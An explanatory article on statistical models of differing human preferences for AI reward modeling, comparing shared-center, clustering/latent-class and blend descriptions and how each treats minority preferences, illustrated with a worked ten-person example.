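# Modeling human preferences: blends of extreme types, deviations from a typical person, and continuous latent dimensions

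## Background: describing a population of preferences

Preference modeling means fitting a statistical model of what people want to their choices, ratings or survey answers. Psychologists, market researchers and builders of recommender systems have done this for decades. Developers of AI assistants now do it too. They collect human judgments of an assistant's responses, use them to fit a reward model (a function that scores each response) and train the assistant to produce responses that score highly.

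People's preferences differ, and a model of a population has to describe how. It can describe each person as a deviation from a typical person, a blend of a few reference profiles, or a point on one or more continuous dimensions. Two of these descriptions can fit the same answers about equally well and still lead to different treatment of someone with unusual tastes. The choice therefore matters for pluralistic alignment, which aims to make AI systems serve people whose values differ.

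### What the data look like

Most reward models learn from pairwise comparisons. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, sometimes adding how much better it is. Few people make many comparisons. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) presents Community Alignment, a dataset in which the median annotator made 67 comparisons. In PRISM, an earlier dataset, the median was 19. It is even rarer for several annotators to judge the same prompt. PRISM has one annotator per prompt, so researchers cannot see two people disagree about the same pair, but Community Alignment includes 2,582 prompts with at least ten annotators each.

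When several people judge the same pair of responses, they often disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined HelpSteer2, a set of 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each, and found that annotators preferred opposite responses in 24% of them, not counting pairs where everyone's preference was slight.

Ratings carry more information per answer than rankings. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people to rate responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and stored its position as a score from 1 to 100. Researchers can turn ratings into a ranking, but not the reverse. But ratings are noisier, since placing a slider takes more thought than picking the better response, and two people who like a response equally may score it differently.

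Surveys reach far more people, though their questions are seldom about AI responses. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) started from the Integrated Values Survey, which has 156,658 respondents in 92 countries, and used language models to turn a sample of respondents' answers into realistic dilemmas, each with a preferred and a dispreferred response. The conversion seems to lose some detail. A simple classifier predicted which of five countries a respondent came from with 89% accuracy from the survey answers and 78% from the synthetic comparisons (chance is 20%).

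All of these records also depend on which responses researchers show people and what instructions they give, so a dataset can show agreement that comes from how it was collected. Zhang and colleagues found that the English responses of 21 language models matched only 41% of human preferences along two broad dimensions of values. If every candidate response to a grieving user is secular, no comparison can reveal who would have wanted a religious one. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *PAL* that annotators who follow a strict rubric report the rubric's criteria rather than their own.

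### From a score to a choice

The standard bridge between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry in 1952. Each option has a score s, and the chance that a person picks A over B depends on the difference:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

Two options with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring option a 73% chance, a two-point lead 88%, and a three-point lead 95%. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so analysts adopt a convention such as setting one score to zero. In a reward model, the score is a learned function of the prompt and the response, so the model can score responses that nobody has compared.

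The model needs few parameters. With ten options, nine free numbers determine the probabilities for all 45 pairs. But it cannot represent rock-paper-scissors cycles, which a group can produce even when each member ranks the options consistently. The more important limitation here is that the basic model gives each response one score for everybody, so it can only treat differences between people's choices as chance.

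The natural fix is to give each person their own scores, and the ideal-point model does this compactly. *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons* (Xu and Davenport, 2020) describes it as placing people and items in one space, where a person prefers whichever item is closer to their ideal point. Chen and colleagues show that the ideal-point model is a Bradley–Terry model in which an item's score is its negative squared distance from the person's ideal point, with the logistic formula above applied to those scores. The ideal-point model can also represent a person who dislikes too much of a feature as much as too little. *As you like it* (2018) contrasts it with the factor models common in recommender systems, which cannot in general do this.

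The example from here on is an invented population of ten people, each with an ideal length for an assistant's answers on a scale from 0 (a single line) to 1 (a full essay). Six people have an ideal of 0.2, three have an ideal of 0.9 and one has an ideal of 0.5. An answer's score for each person is minus ten times the squared distance between its length and that person's ideal. Given a choice between answers of length 0.3 and 0.6, each of the six picks the shorter one 82% of the time, each of the three picks it 6% of the time, and the person at 0.5 picks it 43% of the time.

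Length is a single dimension, so a few comparisons would roughly locate each of these people's ideals, but real responses differ in many ways at once. *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (2024) cites a result that no method can locate a person's ideal when that person answers far fewer comparisons than the space has dimensions, even if the right measure of distance is already known. Any usable model therefore has to draw on other people's answers.

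### Noise within a person, differences between people

Nine of the ten people clearly lean one way or the other on that one question, but pooling all ten people's answers makes the group look nearly indifferent, with about 55% of answers favoring the shorter response. The pooled figure mixes noise within a person, who might answer differently on another day, with preference heterogeneity, meaning lasting differences between people in what they prefer.

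The noise is substantial. In a repeat test for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 74% where the original preference had been strong and 59% where it had been slight. The sample is small, but much older evidence also suggests that people's answers are unstable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites Philip Converse's 1964 finding that people's answers on several political issues correlated only weakly over time, as if many of them had no settled opinion to report.

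Can an analyst separate the noise from the differences? Not with anonymous forced choices, as Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove. Suppose half of all answers favor A. Everybody might be tossing a mental coin. Half the people might firmly prefer A and the other half B. Or nobody might have a preference, on a form that offers no way to say so. The data would be the same in each case. Putting the same question to the same people again is what helps, through a simple formula:

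(chance that two different people disagree) − (chance that one person's two answers disagree) = τ / 2

τ (tau) measures persistent disagreement. If a choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1, τ is the variance across people of each person's average answer over many repetitions. Among the coin-tossers, the chance that two different people disagree and the chance that one person contradicts themselves are both 50%, so τ is 0. In the firmly divided population, different people disagree half the time and nobody contradicts themselves, so τ is 1. In a large population made up like the ten people, choosing between 0.3 and 0.6, the chances are 49% and 26%, so τ is about 0.46. A little under half of the variation in answers comes from lasting differences between people.

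The formula is valid only if people's second answers don't depend on their memory of the first. It also cannot distinguish people who answer at random from people with no preference; that requires an option to abstain. Adding two or three annotators is no substitute for asking the same people again. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels with three annotators per post, acknowledges that a 2–1 split could reflect either a real difference in where people draw the line or one annotator misreading the post.

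Even perfectly consistent annotators can disagree partly because they interpret the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of annotators judging which response is more "helpful", where one takes the word to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Because each answers consistently, their disagreement can be mistaken for purely a difference in values.

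### Three descriptions in one notation

The profile of person i, written θᵢ, consists of the numbers that determine that person's scores. In the example it is one number, the ideal length, but in a reward model it may be a long list. The families of models differ in how they build θᵢ from shared parts and parts specific to each person.

One family starts from a center c and adds a personal deviation:

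θᵢ = c + dᵢ

The usual center is the centroid, the average position of the population. For the ten people it is 0.44, though none of them is at that position. A model can also have several centers, one for each cluster of similar people. If the ten are sorted into two clusters, the person at 0.5 joins the six, and the cluster centers are about 0.243 and 0.9. A latent class model assigns each person to exactly one hidden group and has no deviations, so all members of a group share one profile.

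Another family builds each person as a blend:

θᵢ = wᵢ₁p₁ + wᵢ₂p₂ + … + wᵢₖpₖ

The p's are reference profiles, which are the same for everyone. The w's are person i's membership weights, or shares in each profile, which are nonnegative and sum to one. Reference profiles at the edge of the population are called extreme types, or archetypes. If the short type is at 0.2 and the long type is at 0.9, the six people at 0.2 are entirely short type, the three at 0.9 are entirely long type, and the person at 0.5 is 57% short type and 43% long type.

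Blends can reach every point in the convex hull of the reference profiles, but none outside it. The hull of two points is the segment between them, the hull of three is the triangle with those corners, and the hull of many points on a flat surface is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Someone whose ideal was 1.0 would fall outside the hull of 0.2 and 0.9, and the closest blend, 100% long type, would miss by 0.1. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit in PAL, their reward model, which gives each user weights over a few learned prototypes. These prototypes need not be extreme, which can leave more people outside the hull. With prototypes at 0.3 and 0.8, nine of the ten people would lie outside it.

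A continuous latent model, finally, gives each person a position zᵢ on one or more hidden dimensions, and a shared rule g converts the position into a profile:

θᵢ = g(zᵢ)

No reference profile has special status here, and a person can be at any point. In the example, one dimension is enough, and z can be the ideal length. The scale is arbitrary, so z could instead run from −10 to 10, provided g converted it back to a length.

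| People | Ideal length | Overall center and deviation | Cluster center and deviation | Short type / long type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six | 0.2 | 0.44 − 0.24 | 0.243 − 0.043 | 100% / 0% |
| One | 0.5 | 0.44 + 0.06 | 0.243 + 0.257 | 57% / 43% |
| Three | 0.9 | 0.44 + 0.46 | 0.9 + 0 | 0% / 100% |

Every description in the table gives the right ideal length in every row. The average of 0.44 loses no information as long as the ten deviations are kept with it. The descriptions stop being equivalent when data are scarce and an analyst has to leave out the deviations, the third type, or the extra dimension. Which omission does the least harm depends on the shape of the population. The example was built to have two camps, but Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found a single peak near the balanced middle, with many people well away from it in every direction.

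### Three questions for each description

The first test of a description is whether it preserves a minority, meaning that the fitted model still contains a profile close to the minority's own and still shows how many people hold it. The overall center without its deviations does not preserve the three people at 0.9, because their profile is 0.46 away from it. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues that a single reward model fitted to pooled data weights preferences by how common they are, so it serves a minority poorly even when the minority's members agree perfectly.

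A description averages disagreement away if it replaces differing positions with one value and treats that value as everybody's. On a continuous scale, the result can be a compromise that suits almost no one, like 0.44. With two options, the larger group's preference tends to win. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) imagines 60% of annotators preferring direct answers and 40% preferring careful caveats; training on the average produces direct answers for everyone. The losses also accumulate, since a person in the minority on formality, detail and style gets a poor fit on all three. Averaging is still the right treatment for noise within one person's preferences, so it is important to distinguish that noise from lasting differences between people.

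An aggregation rule turns many people's preferences into one decision or one reward, and it can be honest in two senses.

One desirable property is that people have reason to report truthfully. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) calls a method strategyproof if no labeler can expect a better outcome by misreporting, whatever the others report, and proves that two existing methods for learning from diverse labelers are not strategyproof. Averaging reported ideals isn't either. A person whose ideal is 0.9 can report 1.0 and move the average from 0.44 to 0.45, slightly closer to their ideal.

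In the other sense, a rule is honest if its result does not hide disagreement. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe how fitting one reward to pooled comparisons amounts to an unannounced election, roughly by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average rank. The output is a single score that doesn't show how the votes were split. A rule can be honest in one sense but not the other. Taking the median of the ten ideals, 0.2, gives nobody a reason to lie, but the median alone doesn't show that three people wanted 0.9.

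## One typical person plus individual deviations

The simplest version of this description keeps the center and drops the deviations. Developers use it whenever they fit one Bradley–Terry reward model to everyone's pooled comparisons. This treats everyone as having the same profile, c, and all disagreement as noise.

If a developer pools the answers of the ten people in the example and fits one ideal length to them, the resulting typical person depends on which question was asked. If the only question is whether length 0.3 beats length 0.6, the best-fitting ideal is about 0.42. If the question is 0.8 against 1.0, it is about 0.56. More answers from the same people would not make the two estimates agree, because no single ideal length produces both sets of answers.

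Giving each length its own free score doesn't cure the problem. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that a single Bradley–Terry model cannot in general reproduce a mixture of several. Their proof goes around a circle of three options. In any single Bradley–Terry model,

P(A over B) × P(B over C) × P(C over A) = P(A over C) × P(C over B) × P(B over A)

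because the same three scores appear on both sides in the same places. Now let half of a population give A, B and C scores of 1, 2 and 3, and let the other half give them 1, 2 and 4. The left side comes to about 0.0478 and the right side to about 0.0491, so no single set of scores fits.

The gap is wider for the ten people. With lengths 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the products are 0.113 and 0.098. A single model that matched the group exactly on 0.2 against 0.5 and on 0.5 against 0.9 would predict that 69% of answers favor 0.2 over 0.9, but the true figure is 66%. A difference of three percentage points is easy to miss, so a pooled model can look fairly accurate on group totals even though its one profile describes nobody in the group. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, warns that ignoring differences between people can also bias the reward estimates themselves.

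### Adding the deviations

Transport and marketing researchers have long fitted models that keep the deviations. The most popular is the mixed logit, which applies the logistic choice formula to each person separately and assumes that people's coefficients follow some distribution. Greene and Hensher (2002), in *A Latent Class Model for Discrete Choice Analysis*, write it in this form:

θᵢ = c + Δzᵢ + Γvᵢ

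Here c is the population mean, zᵢ holds recorded facts about the person, such as age, and Δ determines how far those facts shift the profile. The last term is a random deviation, in which vᵢ is a draw from a standard distribution and Γ sets how widely people vary and which tastes go together. Most applications make vᵢ normal, according to *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (Fiebig, Keane and colleagues, 2007), but the model doesn't require this. Greene and Hensher used a triangular distribution in a study of 274 New Zealand drivers so that the model could not estimate that any driver preferred a longer journey.

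Nobody observes vᵢ, so the program fits the model by simulation. It draws many candidate profiles from a trial version of the distribution and calculates how probable each one makes a person's whole series of choices. The average of those probabilities measures how well the trial distribution explains that person's choices. The program then adjusts c, Δ and Γ until the distribution explains everybody's choices as well as possible. To estimate one person's profile, it averages the candidate profiles, giving more weight to those that make the person's choices more probable. Hierarchical Bayes, a closely related method, also puts probability distributions on c and on the spread.

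If people who like long answers also tend to like formal ones, Γ will capture that correlation, and someone's choices about length will shift the estimate of how much formality they want. This helps when data are scarce, but it can overestimate the formality wanted by someone who likes long, chatty answers.

Recent reward models use the same construction. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026), on image generation, models each user's weights as a shared set plus a normally distributed deviation, and recommends this especially when each user supplies only a few comparisons. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty on the squared size of each deviation, which has the same effect as assuming a normal distribution centered on zero.

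Some models let each person differ from the typical person only by a single multiplier, which stretches or compresses all of that person's scores. The multiplier captures how consistently someone chooses, but it cannot make one person like what another dislikes. Fiebig and colleagues argue that consumer researchers often mistake differences in consistency for differences in taste. Models that allowed for differences in consistency did better on all ten of their datasets by two standard criteria.

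All of these models require data showing which answers came from the same person, since lasting differences between people can't be distinguished from noise when choices are anonymous. Shirali and colleagues show that linking each comparison to one other by the same annotator is enough to estimate the variance between people approximately.

### Shrinkage

With few answers per person, each estimate has to lean on the center, and how far it should lean follows from a short calculation. Suppose each answer gives a noisy reading of a person's ideal, with noise variance s, and let V be the variance of ideals between people. The average of n readings, ȳ, has noise variance s/n. Combine that average with the center, using a weight w:

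estimate = c + w(ȳ − c)

Across the population, the expected squared error of this estimate is

w² · s/n + (1 − w)² · V

The term with s/n is noise from the person's own answers. The term with V is the error from pulling people toward a center that isn't theirs. Raising w increases one and reduces the other, and setting the derivative to zero gives the best balance:

w = V / (V + s/n)

*Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) derives the same rule by assuming that the true values follow a normal distribution. The calculation above doesn't need that assumption, but if the distribution isn't normal, a rule other than a simple weighted average may do better.

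For the ten people, c is 0.44 and V is 0.0984. Let s be 0.4, which makes a single answer very rough (its standard deviation is 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1). Suppose the answers of a person at 0.9 average exactly 0.9. After two answers, the weight is 0.0984 / (0.0984 + 0.2) = 0.33, and the estimate is 0.44 + 0.33 × 0.46, or about 0.59. After 20 answers, the estimate is about 0.82.

| Answers per person | Weight on own answers | Estimate when answers average 0.9 | Expected squared error, own answers only | With shrinkage, person at 0.2 | With shrinkage, person at 0.9 |
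|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.200 | 0.048 | 0.117 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.080 | 0.036 | 0.067 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.020 | 0.015 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.0040 | 0.0038 | 0.0040 |

After two answers, shrinkage cuts the average squared error across all ten people from 0.200 to 0.066, because it introduces bias but greatly reduces noise.

Efron and Morris tried the rule on 18 baseball players, predicting each one's batting average for the rest of the 1970 season from his first 45 at-bats. The weight on a player's own record was only 0.21. Total squared error fell by a factor of 3.5, and the prediction improved for 15 of the 18 players.

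### Who bears the cost

Shrinkage helps some people more than others. After two answers, the expected error for a person at 0.9 is more than twice that for a person at 0.2, but still lower than the 0.200 expected from using only that person's answers. Shrinkage increases a person's expected error only if their squared distance from the center is greater than 2V + s/n. After two answers, that means a distance of more than 0.63, and none of the ten people is that far from the center.

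For the three people at 0.9, the more serious change is that shrinkage biases their estimates, which now scatter around 0.59 instead of 0.9. Averaging the three unshrunk estimates would cancel some of the noise, but averaging the shrunk ones doesn't remove the bias. A minority with a clear preference for long answers therefore appears to have only a moderate one.

Shrinkage also makes the whole population look more alike than it is. The variance of the shrunken estimates is on average wV, so after two answers each the ten people would show only about a third of their true variance. Anyone who uses these estimates to count the people in a minority will undercount them. The model's estimate of V doesn't have this problem, so it is a better measure of how much people disagree.

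One of the baseball players was Roberto Clemente, whom Efron and Morris included because he was known to be exceptional. He had batted .400, shrinkage pulled his estimate to .290, and he hit .346 over the rest of the season. To protect people who really are unusual, Efron and Morris cap how far any estimate may move from the person's own record. One version of the cap raised Clemente's estimate to .351 and kept about 80% of the expected reduction in error. But a cap also preserves flukes, and this one made the prediction worse for Thurman Munson, who had started at .178 and went on to hit .316.

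Defenders of shrinkage reply that the pull weakens as data accumulate, as the table shows, but this helps only people who keep answering. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) applies shrinkage to individual raters of AI responses. He points out that if underrepresented groups supply fewer ratings, the method will pull their members hardest. Raj reports that shrinkage helped 71.9% of raters and hurt 28.1%, and recommends a separate check on minority raters where people with extreme views matter to the decision.

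A different distribution of deviations can also reduce the pull toward the typical person. Under a normal distribution, very unusual people are so improbable that the model attributes most of an unusual record to noise. A distribution with heavier tails makes such people more probable, so the model attributes less of the record to noise. *Machine learning and the James–Stein estimator* (Efron, 2023) compares a normal distribution with a flexible curve fitted to data on 6,033 genes, most of which hardly differed between cancer patients and healthy people. For a gene with an observed difference of 4, the normal distribution gives an estimate of 0.901, and the flexible curve gives 2.555.

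Knowing the true shape of the distribution of ideals helps an analyst once someone has given a moderate number of answers, but it can't make up for having almost none. In the ten-person example, it would raise the estimate for the person whose answers average 0.9 only from 0.59 to 0.62 after two answers, but from 0.82 to 0.90 after 20. The analyst also needs data from many people to learn the shape. Efron says there would be little hope of seeing such detail with 20 cases or fewer.

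The remaining option is to let the center vary with recorded facts about people. If those facts predict tastes, the term Δzᵢ pulls each person's estimate toward people like them instead of toward everybody. How much this helps depends on which facts are recorded. Raj tested age, gender, region, education, politics and fluency in English, and found only one reliable link: gender predicted how high people rate in general, but explained less than 2% of the variation. Asking people directly what they value seems to work better. Fiebig and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Harris and Keane in which using consumers' answers about how much they valued each feature of a product doubled a standard measure of fit.

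### Results on AI feedback

Raj's main test uses PRISM's 100-point ratings. A shared reward model predicts the scores, and each rater gets an offset and a slope that convert its output to the way that rater uses the scale. A single conversion for everybody gave a typical error of 25.5 points. Fitting a separate conversion for each rater reduced the error to 23.7 without shrinkage and 23.3 with it. Shrinkage helped more for people with few ratings. Shrunken conversions beat the single conversion once a person had five ratings, while unshrunken ones needed about 20 to match it. At around three ratings, though, shrunken conversions did worse than the single conversion, probably because the shrinkage formula assumes known variances and three ratings are barely enough to fit a slope and an offset.

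Eldagla and colleagues looked for individual differences in which response people prefer and found almost none. On a sample of 200 Community Alignment annotators, their shared component predicted held-out choices about three percentage points better than an off-the-shelf reward model. Adding personal deviations changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. The deviations did not help for annotators with more than 250 comparisons either, and for new annotators with only five, the personal version did about one point worse than the shared one. They also found no reliable gain on PRISM.

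These findings are compatible because Raj's conversions mostly capture how generously people rate. The offset alone accounts for most of the improvement. Neither the offset nor a positive slope can change which of two responses a rater is predicted to prefer, and accuracy on pairs was 68.3% with and without shrinkage.

The evidence doesn't show that the annotators simply agree. Eldagla and colleagues checked that their method could find differences they had planted. On synthetic annotators with conflicting tastes, one shared direction predicted 52% of choices and personal directions predicted 91%. When they planted two opposed groups in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method would therefore probably have found large, simple differences of that kind, but it could have missed weaker ones, or ones that the underlying reward model's internal representation doesn't capture.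 Developers with similar data should check whether personal deviations improve predictions on held-out choices before claiming to serve individuals.

### Does the typical person exist?

A central profile can be a useful reference point for calculation even if nobody has it. In the classic demonstration, *The "Average Man"?* (1952), Gilbert Daniels of the US Air Force used ten body measurements that mattered for clothing design, taken from 4,063 flying personnel. He counted a man as approximately average on a measurement if the man's value was within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean. That band holds roughly the middle 25 to 30% of men and is at least as wide as a full clothing size.

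He then applied the measurements one at a time. Of the 4,063 men, 1,055 were of average height. Of those, 302 also had an average chest, and 143 of these had average sleeve length too. After that the count fell to 73, 28, 12, 6, 3 and 2, and the tenth measurement eliminated the last two.

If about a quarter of people are average on each of ten unrelated dimensions, about one in a million is average on all ten. Body measurements are correlated, which is why 28 men were average on the first five when independence would have left about six, but none was average on all ten. Preferences for AI responses also vary along many dimensions, so possibly nobody is average on all of them.

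How much this matters depends on how demanding people are. Daniels admits that any definition of "approximately average" is arbitrary, and some men would have qualified under a wider one. Someone whose preferences differ slightly from the average on ten features of a response might still be content with the average response. But the average can be a bad choice even on one dimension. In Daniels's example, a doorway built for a man of average height makes roughly half of men stoop, while one built for a man of 6 feet 1 inch lets 95% walk through upright.

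The center can be nearly empty even in one dimension. In a normally distributed population, about 24% of people are within 0.3 standard deviations of the mean. In the ten-person example, that band runs from about 0.35 to 0.53 and contains only the person at 0.5, who belongs to neither camp.

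## Clusters and latent classes: several typical people

When a population has two camps, two typical people can describe it better than one. K-means is a simple way to find them from a numerical profile of each person. The analyst chooses the number of clusters, k, and the program places k centers, often at random. It assigns each person to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its members, and repeats these two steps until nobody changes cluster. The goal is to minimize the sum of squared distances between people and their centers.

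For the ten people and two clusters, the lowest possible total is 0.077, with centers at 0.243 and 0.9. A single center gives 0.984. But the program can miss the best solution. If it starts with the person at 0.5 grouped with the three at 0.9, that cluster's center is 0.8, and the person at 0.5 is as far from 0.8 as from the other center at 0.2. The program may then stop, with a total of 0.12. Analysts therefore run k-means from many starting points and keep the result with the lowest total.

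### Who gets a center

Even the best solution puts the person at 0.5 with the majority. To see why, suppose two groups, of a and b people, each agree perfectly among themselves and are a distance d apart. Putting them in one cluster adds this much to the total:

ab / (a + b) × d²

Merging the person at 0.5 with the six adds 0.077 to the sum of squared distances. Merging that person with the three adds 0.12, and merging the six with the three adds 0.98. With only two centers, k-means groups the person at 0.5 with the six because that merger adds the least.

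In a larger population, a whole group can fail to get its own cluster this way. Suppose 500 people have an ideal of 0.1, another 500 have an ideal of 0.3, and a minority has an ideal of 0.9. If the minority has 30 members, the best two-cluster k-means solution gives it its own center. If it has 29, the best solution instead splits the other 1,000 people, even though their ideals are close, and groups the minority with the people at 0.3, so the minority's estimated ideal is 0.33. If the minority's ideal were 0.6, it would need 143 members to get its own center.

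Because k-means takes into account how far people are from a cluster's center as well as how many there are, it can also favor small groups. In an example from *Approximate Group Fairness for Clustering* (2022), a government that uses k-means to locate parks builds one for 10,000 people in the city and one for each distant suburb of 100.

*Proportionally Fair Clustering* (2019) proposes a different standard. With n people and k centers, any n/k people are entitled to their own center if some location would be closer for all of them. For some populations, no clustering meets this standard exactly. According to *Improved Lower Bounds for Proportionally Fair Clustering* (2026), earlier work proved that there is always a clustering in which no such group could find a center more than about 2.41 times closer for every member. The standard doesn't protect smaller groups. With ten people and two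 centers, a group needs five members, so the three at 0.9 would not be entitled to a center. K-means gives them one only because they are so far from everyone else.

### Latent classes and the EM loop

K-means needs a profile for each person, which is hard to estimate from a few comparisons. A latent class model works directly from the choices. Since each person is in exactly one hidden class, the probability of person i's answers is a weighted sum over the classes:

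π₁Lᵢ₁ + π₂Lᵢ₂ + … + πₖLᵢₖ

Here π₁ is the share of the population in class 1, and Lᵢ₁ is the probability that a member of class 1 would give all of person i's answers.

If the analyst knew who was in each class, fitting the profiles would be easy, and if the analyst knew the profiles, sorting the people would be easy. Expectation-maximization (EM) alternates between the two:

1. Guess a profile and a population share for each class.
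2. Compute each person's probability of belonging to each class. For class 1, this is π₁Lᵢ₁ divided by the whole sum above.
3. Refit each class to everybody's answers, weighting each person's answers by that person's probability of being in the class. Set the class's share to the average of those probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

Suppose the current guess is that 70% of the population belongs to a short class with an ideal length of 0.2, and 30% to a long class with an ideal of 0.9. The person at 0.5 chooses between lengths 0.3 and 0.6 ten times and picks the shorter one four times. Those answers are about 1.5 times as probable under the short class as under the long class. Combined with the class sizes, this gives the person a 78% chance of being in the short class. In the next refit, their answers count 78% toward the short class and 22% toward the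 long one.

If the classes had been equal in size, the figure would have been 61%. The model therefore tends to assign people with ambiguous answers to larger classes, much as shrinkage moves estimates for people with few answers toward the center.

A round of EM never makes the fit worse, but EM, like k-means, can converge to a poor solution. Shirali and colleagues also caution that identifying the true types requires additional assumptions.

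### Uncertainty about a class is not partial membership

The 78% in this example measures uncertainty about which single class the person is in, so it is not a membership weight. Chen and Gu (2023), in *A Spectral Method for Identifiable Grade of Membership Analysis with Binary Responses*, contrast this with a model in which a person can belong partly to several types. In that model, the person's chance of giving an answer is the average of the types' chances, weighted by the person's membership in each.

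The two assumptions lead to different predictions. Suppose one type always picks the shorter answer and the other always picks the longer. If someone has a 50% chance of being either type, we can't predict their first choice, but their second will match it. If they are instead half one type and half the other, their two choices will differ half the time.

As a person gives more answers, their class probabilities usually move toward 0 or 100%, while their membership weights can stay at 57% and 43%. If the person at 0.5 picks the shorter answer 43 times out of 100, the model above gives them a probability of almost 100% of being in the short class. If they pick it 37 times, it gives them a 99.9% probability of being in the long class. Neither class fits, since members of the short class would pick the shorter answer about 82 times and members of the long class about six. Analysts should therefore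 check how well a class predicts its members' answers, even when the model assigns them to it with high probability.

### One reward model per group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) was an early application of clustering to AI assistants. The method starts with a preset number of groups, each with its own reward model. It assigns each person entirely to the group whose reward model makes that person's choices most probable, then refits each reward model to its members' choices and repeats both steps. The assignment step ignores group size, so when a person's choices fit two groups almost equally well, the larger group has no advantage. Finally, the method trains the assistant to do as well as possible for the worst-served group.

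Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of people with opposing preferences. When the groups were equally large, a single reward model predicted 70% of the second group's choices. When the first group was ten times larger, accuracy for the second fell to 42%, worse than guessing. Their method, which trains a separate reward model for each group, sorted all 60 simulated training users correctly within four rounds. But those users were split evenly between the groups, so the test doesn't show whether the method would find a small minority.

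Small groups are also a problem in the refitting step, because a reward model trained on a few people's answers can fit the noise in them. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving everyone outside a group a small weight, called a leak, when refitting that group's reward model. In tests with simulated users who judged robot movements, the leak improved average results for the worst-off 30% of users in all four environments. The largest gain was from 0.364 to 0.481 on a scale from 0 to 1.

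But a leak can also let outsiders outweigh a very small group. With a leak of 0.05 and a population of 100, a group of three has a total weight of 3, and the 97 outsiders have 4.85.

Kim and colleagues also compared their joint method with k-means on profiles fitted separately to each user. They used the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much closer people are to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. With two clusters the methods were nearly tied, at 0.64 and 0.62. With five, the joint method scored 0.54 and k-means 0.27. Each user had given only 50 labels, and the joint method could pool labels from similar users while forming the clusters.

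A model trained to imitate one group can also exaggerate how that group differs from others. Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization*, used k-means to sort 348 annotators of English tweets into three clusters, and trained a language model to imitate each cluster. The most lenient cluster called about 22% of tweets sexist and the strictest about 64%. After preference training on tweets where the clusters disagreed, the models for those two clusters called 1.5% and 95% of tweets sexist. Including tweets where the clusters agreed in the training fixed the problem.

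It is still unclear how much separate reward models help with real annotators. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) took 21 workers who had compared summaries and divided them into two groups. The groups' models correctly predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of choices, and a single model correctly predicted 52.1%. All three are close to guessing, and the differences are too small to support a conclusion without error bars.

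### MoPLEx: learning classes from rankings

Pairwise comparisons may not contain enough information to reveal the groups, so *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses rankings of several responses. It fits a mixture of Plackett–Luce models, which extend the Bradley–Terry model to rankings. A Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best response from the whole set, then the best of the rest, and so on. At each stage, the chance of choosing a response is proportional to e raised to its score. For a person whose ideal length is 0.2, the chance of choosing 0.2 first from lengths 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 is 71%, and the chance of then choosing 0.5 over 0.9 is 98%. Multiplying these gives a 69% chance of that ranking.

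Each class in MoPLEx has its own Plackett–Luce model, built by adding a small set of trainable weights to a shared language model. Before training, the method lengthens each ranking by generating extra responses and placing them, unordered, below the ones that annotators ranked. This placement is an approximation, but over 81% of the generated responses fell below the existing ones when the researchers scored them. EM then alternates between computing the probability that each ranking belongs to each class and refitting the classes.

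Longer rankings are expensive, because the program must score every response under every class. MoPLEx runs the full calculation only for a few responses, called anchors, and estimates the other scores from them:

r(y) ≈ r(y₀) + ∇r(y₀) · (h(y) − h(y₀))

Here r is the score, y₀ is an anchor, and h(y) is the list of numbers the model takes as input to represent response y. The gradient ∇r(y₀) measures how the anchor's score would change if its input numbers changed slightly. The method averages the estimates from all the anchors.

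Li, Wang and colleagues report errors below 5%, but these are average squared relative errors, which correspond to a typical error of up to about 22% of the score for the responses least like the anchor. The approximation reduced final accuracy only slightly, from 75.6% to 75.0%, and cut computing time and memory by up to a factor of three.

The researchers tested MoPLEx on two datasets. UltraFeedback contains rankings of four responses to each prompt by four criteria: helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. They treated each criterion as a class and kept only prompts on which the criteria produced different rankings, which left 3,612 rankings for training. The other dataset, Persona, provided 1,905 training comparisons from 12 synthetic demographic profiles.

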